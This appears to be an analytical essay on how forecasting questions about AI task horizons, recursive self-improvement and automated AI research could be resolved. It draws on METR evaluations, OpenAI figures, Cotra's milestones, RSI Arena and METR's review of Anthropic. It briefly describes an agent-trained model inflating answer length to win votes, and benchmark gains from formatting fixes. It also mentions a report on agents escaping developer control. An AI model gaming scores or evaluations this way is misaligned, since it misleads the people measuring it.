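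METR can also change a figure after publishing it. It first estimated about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, but on 3 March 2026 it lowered this to about 12 hours after correcting a mistake in regularisation, a setting that stops a fitted curve from following chance variation too closely. A market on whether any model would pass 13 hours could have resolved YES in February, then looked wrong two weeks later. Bettors would have needed to know beforehand whether the first figure or the corrected one would count.

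A model may have no published time horizon. METR has limited capacity and says its list is not a complete record of the most capable models. When it updated its page in May 2026, it had not published time horizons for Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. It also publishes estimates only once a model is public, so a much better agent inside a company would have no published estimate before its release.

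METR's latest update addresses some of this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports new METR evaluations of public models. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage. But METR estimated how long those tasks would take, which costs far less than paying people to work for months but makes the figures easier to dispute when a bet depends on them.

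### A forecast that came true too soon

*Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* (Ren and Khoja, 2025), dated 30 December 2025, gave a 90% probability that by the end of March 2027, AI agents would be able to complete software engineering tasks that take people eight hours or more, with a success rate of at least 50%. METR's evaluation or another public one would settle the forecast. METR added Opus 4.6 to its evaluation on 20 February 2026, with a time horizon well above eight hours, less than two months after the forecast and over a year before the deadline.

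Ren and Khoja got the direction right, but the question was too easy. Opus 4.5's time horizon was already close to five hours, and even if the horizon doubled only every seven months, it would pass eight hours in about five months. Anyone who accepted the existing trend would therefore have learned little from a YES.

February's figure did not settle the question either, because the interval for Opus 4.6 began at five hours and the true horizon could still have been below eight. In May, METR put Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, which removed most of that doubt.

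The wording is also ambiguous. "Tasks that would take humans 8+ hours" could mean that the curve must be at 50% or higher for an eight-hour task, or that the agent must complete half of a set of tasks that all take eight hours or longer. An agent with a 12-hour horizon and the same b as Opus 4.5 would have predicted success rates of 56% at 8 hours, 46% at 16 and 36% at 32. It would average 46% on an equal mix of these tasks, so the question would resolve YES on the first reading and NO on the second.

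The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, asked for forecasts of 80% horizons in 2026. It reported that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The practical advantage of an 80% horizon is that it falls among shorter tasks, where METR has more data. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about four hours in early 2026, two doublings below the 16-hour limit. Two doublings take 8 months at the faster rate and 14 at the slower one, so an 80% horizon question that closes in December 2027 would probably have the same problem as a 50% question does today.

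### Success rates on OpenAI's own research

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a scoring program. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from November, reports success rates for tasks that OpenAI researchers actually gave to coding agents. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents' estimated rate of unaided success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

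Eight months after METR estimated a public model's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, OpenAI's agents still failed most tasks of four to eight hours. This weakens the case for citing the resolution of Ren and Khoja's question as evidence that AI can do a day of real research work. It also fits poorly with OpenAI's September announcement of an automated research intern, which Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes as able to do some tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days.

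The rates also vary widely by kind of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI with others from its report, as covered in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). It mixes broad categories with narrower tasks, so some rows may overlap.

| Kind of work | Unaided success |
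|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

The agents did worst at writing code for running models, although AI usually does best on programming benchmarks. This may be because OpenAI's existing systems are large and hard to understand without experience, or because those tasks were longer. In either case, a single time horizon would hide a threefold difference between kinds of work at one company.

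The rise since March does not measure only the agents' improvement. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. The agents improved less than the rates suggest if researchers learned to pick suitable tasks, and more if researchers grew more ambitious. METR avoids this problem by giving different models the same tasks. Success is also harder to recognise in real work, and TechRadar reports that assignments that seem finished can contain mistakes people have to correct.

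### Do the charts mislead?

Technologist and author Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. He uses company data to calculate an 80% horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools.

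He compares these with an estimate from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five-point increase in the index. By this method, the benchmark horizon is 33 times the horizon at OpenAI and 41 times the horizon at Google. The original AI 2027 scenario, a widely read forecast of very rapid AI progress, is too high by a factor of more than 100.

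Part of this gap is expected. The people METR times are new to each task, while OpenAI's researchers know their own projects. Naam acknowledges that METR thought familiarity could make an expert up to ten times faster. That would leave a factor of roughly three or four unexplained. The benchmark figure is also partly extrapolated. Multiplying 16 minutes by 33 gives nearly nine hours, but the highest 80% horizon Naam cites from METR's chart is four hours.

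His claim about the growth rate is harder to assess, because it depends on the choice of 80%. A rough check is to put METR's curve through OpenAI's two success rates for each month, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for the two groups of tasks:

| Rough horizon at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
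| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

A curve through two points gives only rough estimates. Naam is right that the 80% horizon has barely moved, but the 50% horizon has grown almost as fast as the benchmark trend he criticises. Agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones, which is possible if they fail some tasks for reasons that have little to do with length, such as missing context or a vague request.

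The 80% figures are also the less reliable half of the comparison. In this calculation they are far below the two-hour tasks that supply the data. If Fithian's result applies to OpenAI's work, they also fall in a range, 2 to 30 minutes, where task length barely predicts difficulty, so a small gain in ability could change them a lot.

Naam's main objection still holds. By the rough calculation, OpenAI's 50% horizon in October was about a fifth of what METR had measured for Opus 4.6 in February. METR's number is therefore probably several times too high for forecasting unaided research at an AI company.

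METR has long said that its tasks are cleaner than real work, and its November update, published the same day as Naam's essay, partly addresses the criticism. As well as longer tasks, the update includes more open-ended ones that depend on judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and that METR's staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but some capabilities continued to improve exponentially.

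These results support Naam's view that a trend on checkable tasks doesn't automatically apply to other work. They don't show how large the gap is, and a rate of improvement can't be calculated from a score of zero. The strength of the evidence depends on how many evaluations the models designed. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the shadow evaluations, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results, but that much more work was needed.

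### Long tasks and open tasks

A long horizon is some evidence of autonomy, because the agent has to keep track of what it has tried, recover from errors and decide what to do next without asking anyone. METR's typical example of a task lasting several hours is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier attempts. An agent that loses track after an hour of such work is unlikely to complete a research project, so a short horizon would be good evidence that an AI can't do research autonomously.

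The reverse doesn't follow, because METR's tasks, like other benchmarks with a fixed score, come with the goal and the test of success already chosen. METR's original paper, as quoted in Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, says that automatic scoring tends to "reduce task open-endedness, and the need for sensible value judgments". The paper adds that its tasks involve no other agents, seldom require careful use of a limited resource and rarely punish a mistake. METR later found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their output as a whole instead of relying on an automatic score.

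Tasks that take people the same number of hours can also involve quite different kinds of work. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that people need about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, and interviews with two leading contributors suggested that most of the time goes into ideas that fail. Those hours are mostly spent finding out which ideas to abandon, which the agents in the shadow evaluations did badly, whereas 16 hours of debugging may involve many necessary steps towards a known goal.

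METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve the speedrun's record. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, improved it by about 1% and 1.5%. Humans would have achieved about 4% with the full budget, at an estimated cost of $2,500 per 1%. That cost estimate is very uncertain, and newer models may do better, but even the speedrun has a fixed goal and a clear score.

Even forecasters who expect very fast progress seem to treat length and openness differently. Ren and Khoja gave an 80% probability that by the end of 2028, AI will be able to rewrite a program of more than 500,000 lines from C into Rust. That would be an enormous task for people, but the existing program defines what the new one must do, and its tests help to check the result. They gave only a 40% probability that by then AI will outperform most mathematicians in every area of research, with little or no human input, even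 in supplying definitions and conjectures. Requiring success in every area explains some of the difference, but the AI would also have to decide what is worth proving.

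## What do questions about recursive self-improvement ask?

Forecasters can also ask directly about recursive self-improvement, or RSI, but people use the term for several claims that could come true years apart.

The strictest claim about recursive self-improvement (RSI) is that AI develops its successors in a closed loop without people. Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index* (2026), a benchmark of how well models do the research behind the next model, defines RSI this way. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the closed loop as a stage not yet reached, in which Claude could continuously improve future versions of itself.

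A weaker claim is that AI makes AI research faster. In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark distinguishes a "maximalist" version of recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI designs its own successor, from a "prosaic" version, in which AI companies become more productive at a compounding rate. He thinks the prosaic version has started at Anthropic. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) covers both by defining RSI as AI helping with its own research and development in a way that feeds back on itself.

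A third claim is that an AI company could do without its human researchers. This differs from the second claim, because AI could make research five times faster while people still choose every experiment. The third claim could also be true with no gain in speed, if agents could do the research alone but only slowly.

Some researchers use the term even more loosely. ICLR (2026) hosted a workshop on RSI whose examples included agents that rewrite their own prompts. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) separates such cases from a true loop by testing whether a change that the system keeps affects how it produces the next improvement. An agent that finds a faster algorithm for someone else's program fails this test, while one that rewrites its own code passes if the new version then looks for the next change.

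### Three gains of 5%

Manifold's *When will an AI system complete 3 autonomous self-improvement cycles* requires a single system to identify a change to its own training, architecture or inference pipeline (the software that runs the finished model), make the change, and gain at least 5% on a standardised benchmark. It must do this three times in a row with no human intervention in between. Choosing from a list of improvements that people wrote doesn't count, and the result needs independent verification.

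The rule against lists is good because it leaves the system to decide what to try. But the 5% gain could be relative, which would take a system from 40% to 42%, or in percentage points, which would take it to 45%. Three relative gains of 5% would also be impossible for a system that starts above about 86%, because they multiply the score by 1.05³, or about 1.16, and would take it past 100%.

The criteria don't name a benchmark either, and a small one makes the first gain easy to get by luck. Suppose a benchmark has 30 questions and the system has a 50% chance of answering each correctly. A gain of five percentage points then requires two more correct answers. If the system starts from its average score of 15 and tries ten changes that have no effect, there is about a 97% chance that at least one will appear to produce this gain. The second and third gains are harder because each has to beat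 a lucky score, but the criteria don't limit the number of attempts.

Even a real gain in score may not show that a system has become better at improving itself. The system could raise its score by changing its inference pipeline to think for longer, or to answer each question several times and pick the most common answer. The criteria allow this because they don't hold the compute used per answer constant.

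Some existing systems come close to fitting the question's wording. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own code, tests each new version and keeps an archive of agents to modify further. If a resolver counts an agent's code as part of its inference pipeline, a YES would need only three verified gains of the right size. According to *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), 69% of 45 self-improving systems work towards a target that a machine can check, such as a test suite or an answer key. A benchmark is also such a target, so a YES could come from the kind of improvement that is already easiest for AI.

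The event is at least observable, because a university group could run the three cycles on a small open model and publish the logs, and outsiders could repeat the final tests. However, a YES based on such a group's work would be weak evidence of what the strongest models can do, and an AI company could complete the same cycles without anyone outside knowing.

An older Metaculus question about AI that designs other AI doesn't require a gain, so it doesn't ensure that anything improves. It resolves when an AI system could, if asked, build a general-purpose programming system that can write a speech-transcription system from scratch. According to the background text, such an AI could presumably also design upgrades to itself, which would lead to recursive self-improvement.

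That doesn't follow. A coding model can download public speech recordings and train a standard transcription model with a standard script of under 100 lines. Training a new coding model first would cost far more, but it could follow a known method. Some forecasters argued in the comments that AI already met the condition. Others seem to have read "from scratch" as requiring a new design, which would be a much better test of research. If no new design is required, every system in the chain could be worse than the one that built it.

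### A $10 million training run

Manifold's *Any frontier AI company states AI fully managed >$1M training run* is about whether a company trusts an AI agent with an expensive job. It has four main conditions:

- The agent starts and manages a single training run, and chooses at least one important setting itself, such as the learning rate (how much the model changes at each step).
- It can change settings or move computing power without a person reviewing the change first, and can resume after a failure without permission.
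- Renting the hardware for the run would cost more than $10 million.
- OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind confirms all this in an official publication by 31 December 2027.

A person may still approve the project at the outset, which is a sensible limit on interventions and much clearer than a count of instructions. But the threshold is $1 million in the question's title and $10 million in its detailed criteria, so a company that announced a $3 million run would meet only the first. An automated system generated the question from a research paper, which may explain the mismatch.

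Only the company can observe the event, so the question resolves NO if the company doesn't disclose it. According to the question's rationale, companies might keep quiet to avoid regulation or looking reckless. Even a company that wanted to publicize the event might not mention whether its agent needed permission to resume after a hardware failure, so a strict resolver could reject an announcement that most readers would accept.

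People could most easily satisfy the criteria by designing the whole run themselves, then letting an agent pick the learning rate and watch for problems. Software has tuned such settings automatically for years. The new model doesn't need to be better than the agent that trained it, or even useful. A YES would therefore be good evidence that a company delegates expensive work to AI, but not that AI can improve AI.

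### A prediction marked by its author

At the end of 2024, Rob Toews, a partner at the investment firm Radical Ventures, predicted major progress in 2025 on AI systems that can autonomously build better AI systems. A Manifold market on this prediction, *Major progress will be made on building AI systems*, resolves however Toews decides, even if its creator disagrees.

This makes the market easy to resolve, since anyone can read the verdict, but it also means traders were forecasting Toews's opinion of his own prediction. The prediction sets no threshold for "major progress". The milestone Toews described as most meaningful was a paper written entirely by AI and accepted at a top AI conference, but the prediction could come true without it.

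In *Grading Our 2025 AI Predictions*, Toews (2025) marked the prediction "Right". He cited papers by AI systems from Sakana, Intology and Autoscience that had passed peer review, OpenAI's plan for an AI researcher, and several new companies that want to build self-improving AI. In the same passage, he wrote that no one had yet made recursive self-improvement work.

Both statements can be true, because progress towards a goal doesn't require reaching it. But he cited papers, plans and investment, none of which shows an AI system building a better one. A trader who bet NO because they correctly expected no self-improving AI in 2025 would still have lost.

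### What if the company fired its researchers?

Some forecasters define their thresholds by what would happen if the human staff left. In an earlier set of predictions, Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, defined "full automation of AI R&D" as the point at which the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) calls the 25% fairly arbitrary and adds the milestones of adequacy, parity and supremacy.

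To compare the definitions, let B be the rate of progress with both people and AIs, A the rate with AIs alone, and H the rate with people alone.

| Threshold | What it means | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | AIs alone make at least some progress | A > 0 |
| Parity | Removing the AIs slows progress more than removing the people | A > H |
| Full automation | Firing all technical staff slows progress by less than 25% | A > 0.75 × B |
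| Supremacy | Removing the people makes progress faster | A > B |

Cotra explains adequacy with farming. Without machines, harvests would probably fall by well over 90%, but without people they would fall by 100%, because machines can't run a farm by themselves. Farm machines are therefore very useful but not adequate. The two losses can add up to more than 100% because people and machines make each other more productive.

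Faster progress likewise doesn't show that AI can do research without people. AI-attributable acceleration, the factor by which AI has sped up progress, is B divided by H, so it doesn't include A, the rate for AIs alone. If AI has doubled the rate of progress, B/H is 2, but A could still be zero. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) describes a case like this. It estimates that an AI that matches the best human programmers, but works faster and more cheaply, would multiply the rate of progress in AI software by five. In its main scenario, elite human scientists still direct the research.

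The most cited threshold of this kind is the Superhuman AI Researcher, or SAR, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. Its definition has changed considerably:

- In April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland defined a SAR as an AI that can do the job of the best human AI researcher 30 times faster, with 30 times as many agents as the company has researchers, on 5% of its computing budget. It must also match other top researchers in their own specialities.
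- In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) said that a SAR can "fully automate AI R&D, making all human researchers obsolete".
- In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, described it as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers with no AI.

The first version is very demanding. A company with 1,000 researchers would need 30,000 agents, each working 30 times as fast as the best human. Together they would do as much work as 900,000 such people. The second version is close to supremacy in Cotra's sense, since obsolete researchers add nothing. The third, taken literally, is much closer to parity, because it compares AIs alone with people alone.

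This difference could decide who wins a bet. Suppose B is 100, A is 45, and the best human researchers would reach 40 without AI. The company would prefer the AIs to those researchers, so it has a SAR by the November description. But firing its own staff would cut progress from 100 to 45, a loss of 55%, so its researchers are far from obsolete and the company fails Cotra's test of full automation.

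*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) similarly describes the group's Automated Coder as an AI good enough that the leading company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A company could make that choice even if losing its engineers would hurt it badly.

The names of the AI 2027 milestones add to the confusion. A contributor to the discussion *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* reads the milestones as requirements on an AI's weakest relevant skill. On that reading, an AI that beat every human researcher at designing experiments but often misread the results would be superhuman in the ordinary sense but would not count as a superhuman AI researcher (SAR).

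### Thresholds set by the companies

AI companies have their own thresholds for self-improvement, which determine what safeguards they promise. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research, as shown either by an agent that outperforms human research scientists or by a generational improvement in models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

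The second sign is about speed, so a model could reach Critical while people still did essential work. The comparison with 2024 also doesn't isolate AI's contribution, because several times more computing power and a larger staff would speed up progress too.

An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a threshold called AI R&D-4, which AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt quotes as the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". A model could cross this threshold long before Anthropic could do without its senior researchers, who decide what the junior ones work on. The threshold is still demanding because "fully" means the model must do everything such a junior researcher does, including the tasks that are hardest for AI.

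Manifold lists markets on when an OpenAI model will reach the High and Critical thresholds. Traders need to know which version of OpenAI's framework will apply, because OpenAI can change the thresholds before a market closes.

### An experiment that nobody will run

Most of these definitions depend on a comparison with something that didn't happen. No company is likely to fire its researchers to find out whether progress slows by 20% or 30%. Cotra expects adequacy to be especially hard to notice, because nobody would hand research over to AIs that could barely do it. In April 2026, she thought agents left alone would probably get catastrophically stuck within weeks, but she wouldn't have been totally shocked to learn they had already reached adequacy.

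Even a company that ran the experiment would have to decide how long it should last and how much computing power the agents should get. On the first day without researchers, jobs that people had designed would still be running, so progress might not slow at all. After six months, the company would have used up its human-made plans, and a lack of new ideas would be much easier to see. If the computing supply kept growing, though, models might improve just because the agents repeated the old recipe on more hardware.

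The alternative is to ask employees what they think would happen. They know the work better than anyone, but a forecasting question would then resolve on their guess. It is more informative to run a small version of the experiment, in which agents get a model, a budget and some computing power, and people stay out of the research.

### Ten agents train a model

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment in *RSI Arena*. Ten agents, each based on a different frontier model, started from the same NVIDIA base model, which had learned to predict text but not to work as an assistant. Each agent had six days, up to 1,000 GPU-hours on a shared cluster and $300 for calls to its own model. The researchers told the agents to train the strongest model possible. People didn't choose the training data, write the training code or name a target benchmark.

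For comparison, Huang and colleagues used the assistant that NVIDIA itself had made from the same base model. They measured progress on each benchmark as the share of the distance covered:

progress = 100 × (agent's model − base model) ÷ (NVIDIA's assistant − base model)

All ten agents produced working assistants. The best, trained by GPT-6 Astra, covered a median of 76% of the distance across 12 benchmarks. Volunteers also compared pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote them. After adjustment for length and formatting, Astra's model was level with NVIDIA's, at 1,095 points to 1,094. Without the adjustment, NVIDIA's led by 1,182 to 1,161.

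In a second stage, each agent received the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it. Eight of the ten narrowed the gap to NVIDIA's model in the adjusted ratings, and Astra's median benchmark progress rose to 87%. But the median change on benchmarks across all ten agents was only two points, and agents that gained more votes didn't tend to gain more on benchmarks.

These results are good evidence that agents can do one substantial part of AI development for days without a person directing the research. Outsiders can check much of this evidence because the team livestreamed the agents' work and released the models. That makes RSI Arena far easier to observe than a training run inside a company.

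It also shows that a benchmark gain can mean little. One agent's model scored 2.3% on a set of hard science questions, largely because 1,504 of its 1,584 answers lacked a final line in the required format. An agent that fixed this could gain far more than 5% without teaching the model any science. Votes have a similar weakness, since the longer answer won 72% of the first stage's decisive votes between answers of different lengths. The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained the most in the second stage, and its median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens (words or parts of words). But another agent's model gained 98 points with almost no change in length, so length can't explain every improvement.

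RSI Arena falls short of Cotra's adequacy for a different reason. Its agents were catching up with an existing assistant, using published methods and mostly public data. Adequacy requires agents to advance AI research, where they would have no published method to follow. Six days is also too short to rule out her prediction that unaided agents would get stuck within weeks. Astra submitted its final first-stage model after 43 hours, although it kept training until near the end.

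People still ran the cluster, restarted sessions and imposed a limit when the agents reserved so much memory that GPUs sat idle. This help didn't include guidance on how to train a model, but it would break a ban on all human contact. The scale was also small. At an assumed $2.50 per GPU-hour, a $10 million training run would use about 580 times as much computing as all ten agents did in the first stage. Each agent ran only once, so the results don't show how reliably it would succeed again.

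The most important limit is that the experiment did not close the loop, which would require the newly trained model to do the next round of research. GPT-6 Astra trained a separate, smaller model, then carried out the second stage itself, unchanged but with its notes and code from the first. If the new model got better results than Astra on the same budget, that would show that the improvement had carried over into research ability. But the NVIDIA model has only about 30 billion parameters and is very unlikely to outdo Astra as a researcher. A fair test would have to start from a model much closer to the frontier, and the companies that own the strongest of those would have to agree to the experiment.

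## Can measurements made inside AI companies resolve the question?

AI companies already keep records of what their agents do and how fast their models improve, so they can produce evidence without a new experiment. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic let METR examine some of those records. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated, how much of the acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it. METR published its conclusions on 5 November.

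In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what it saw, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and headcount, counts of code, staff surveys, and internal documents about research that AI had contributed on its own. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees, though some sensitive topics were off limits.

### Nearly twice as fast

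The main evidence that METR could publish comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Based on all its evidence, including some it couldn't publish, METR judges that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

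The estimate depends on which models it includes. Anthropic's technical card for Haiku 5.5 gave a figure of 1.7, which is lower than METR's. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes the difference to its inclusion of newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says METR had scores for three recent unreleased models, which finished training between July and October.

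| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic's card for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR, including newer unreleased models | 1.9 |
| Toby Ord's reading of the scores | 1.4 |

A forecasting question with a threshold of 1.8 would therefore resolve NO on Anthropic's card and YES on METR's estimate, even though both use the same company's index.

The philosopher Toby Ord gets 1.4 by treating one model, Mythos, differently. He points out, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, that Mythos came from a much bigger training run and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. A jump can look like a steeper trend when only a few models come after it. Suppose an index normally rises by 15 points a year and a single large run adds 8 more. The index rises 23 points that year, about 1.5 times the usual rate, but growth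 falls back to 15 the next year. Ord's reading and METR's therefore predict different scores for 2027, so another year of data should help decide between them, if Anthropic shares it.

METR repeated its analysis with other statistical methods, with other benchmarks, and with some models left out, and nearly every version still gave a factor of about two. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, adds that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, not on the test scores. If that's true, Ord can't answer the stronger part of the case.

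Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own past ones. METR says that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its models may have been less tuned to the tests than its rivals' were. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, checked this with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but was convinced by it. Still, a company that starts behind can improve twice as fast for a while without AI doing any of its research.

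The AECI mostly measures tasks that are easy to check, and METR doesn't know how much progress on messier work has accelerated. The index could also miss real progress. For example, scores on maths benchmarks have not accelerated much, although AI has recently helped people prove results that mathematicians had sought for decades.

The evidence on autonomy is much weaker. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting people, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, summarised METR's view as saying that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR's investigation therefore supports a YES on acceleration and, for October 2026, a NO on autonomy.

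### How much of it was AI?

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, with a lot of uncertainty. METR had to infer this figure because nobody ran Anthropic without AI for comparison. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but Rodriguez reports that METR thinks they can't explain why it has lasted. The timing also fits, since the scores began to climb faster around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours at a time. Many of Anthropic's researchers also say AI has greatly sped up their area, in one case because people can give Claude ten ideas and see which ones work.

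This argument is reasonable, but it works only if the list of alternative explanations is complete. METR itself thinks that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration on public measures, which apparently came from reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Human researchers developed that technique, so it would have been wrong to take the earlier acceleration as proof that AI was doing the research.

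It would also be easy to misread the 80%. It doesn't mean that AI does 80% of the research or that it makes research 80% faster. If the earlier rate of progress is 1 and the current rate is 1.9, then:

- The acceleration is 1.9 − 1 = 0.9, and AI's share of it is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.
- Without that share, the current rate would be 1.9 − 0.72 = 1.18.
- The AI-attributable acceleration is therefore 1.9 / 1.18, or about 1.6.

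The true factor is probably somewhat higher, because this calculation leaves out the help AI already gave researchers in the earlier period. On the same assumptions, Anthropic's total rate would have to reach about 2.7 times the old rate before AI alone accounted for a doubling.

Employees give much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, those who used Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because a company speeds up less than its individual employees. A researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait just as long for experiments to finish running on the company's GPUs.

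In May, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey's sample size, framing and lack of detail when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. It judged that the report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's own earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such survey questions.

Counting code avoids the guesswork. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled what each researcher gets done. But he has to assume that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. If half of the new code were padding, the increase in useful code would be fourfold instead of eightfold. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

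### What the redactions hide

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and say whether its findings depended on redacted material. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German repost of METR's report, shows that METR also listed the main evidence it could and could not discuss.

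The public version leaves out the analysis of bottlenecks and most of the reasoning behind the 80%. Readers learn that METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, data or computing power would halt progress over the next 12 months, but they can't see why. METR isn't confident in that conclusion, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. In a few cases, Anthropic considered information too sensitive to show even to METR.

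More openness might not have produced agreement. METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to combine them. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team. A resolver who relies on METR's conclusion would adopt the majority view of a divided team without the evidence needed to decide whether the minority view had merit.

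METR seems as independent as one could reasonably expect. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. But it can't repeat the investigation unless Anthropic gives it access again, so a forecasting question that names a second METR assessment as its source could easily go unresolved.

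Companies don't always redact this much. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and they redacted nothing important to its conclusions apart from exceptions noted in the text. That report was about whether AI agents might escape their developers' control. Information on how to speed up AI research is worth far more to competitors, so companies have a stronger reason to hide the evidence that forecasters need.

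McCandlish defended the redactions in a reply that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. This argument is reasonable, and it gets stronger as AI becomes more useful for research. Forecasters therefore can't count on seeing more of the evidence in 2027 or 2028 than they did this year.

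He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands relative to its Responsible Scaling Policy. METR and Anthropic had already reached different conclusions on that last point.

### One threshold, two readings

The policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which Rodriguez describes as the point at which AI lets Anthropic make two years of research progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development more closely.

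In August, Anthropic judged that it had not reached this point. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports the company's view that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not doubled its speed. Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low". A blog post about the company's assessment, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic was less confident in this rating than before, because its models had become too capable for its best tests.

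METR reviewed public and private versions of that risk report and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", KSL reports. Anthropic had written that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought progress had apparently already crossed the threshold.

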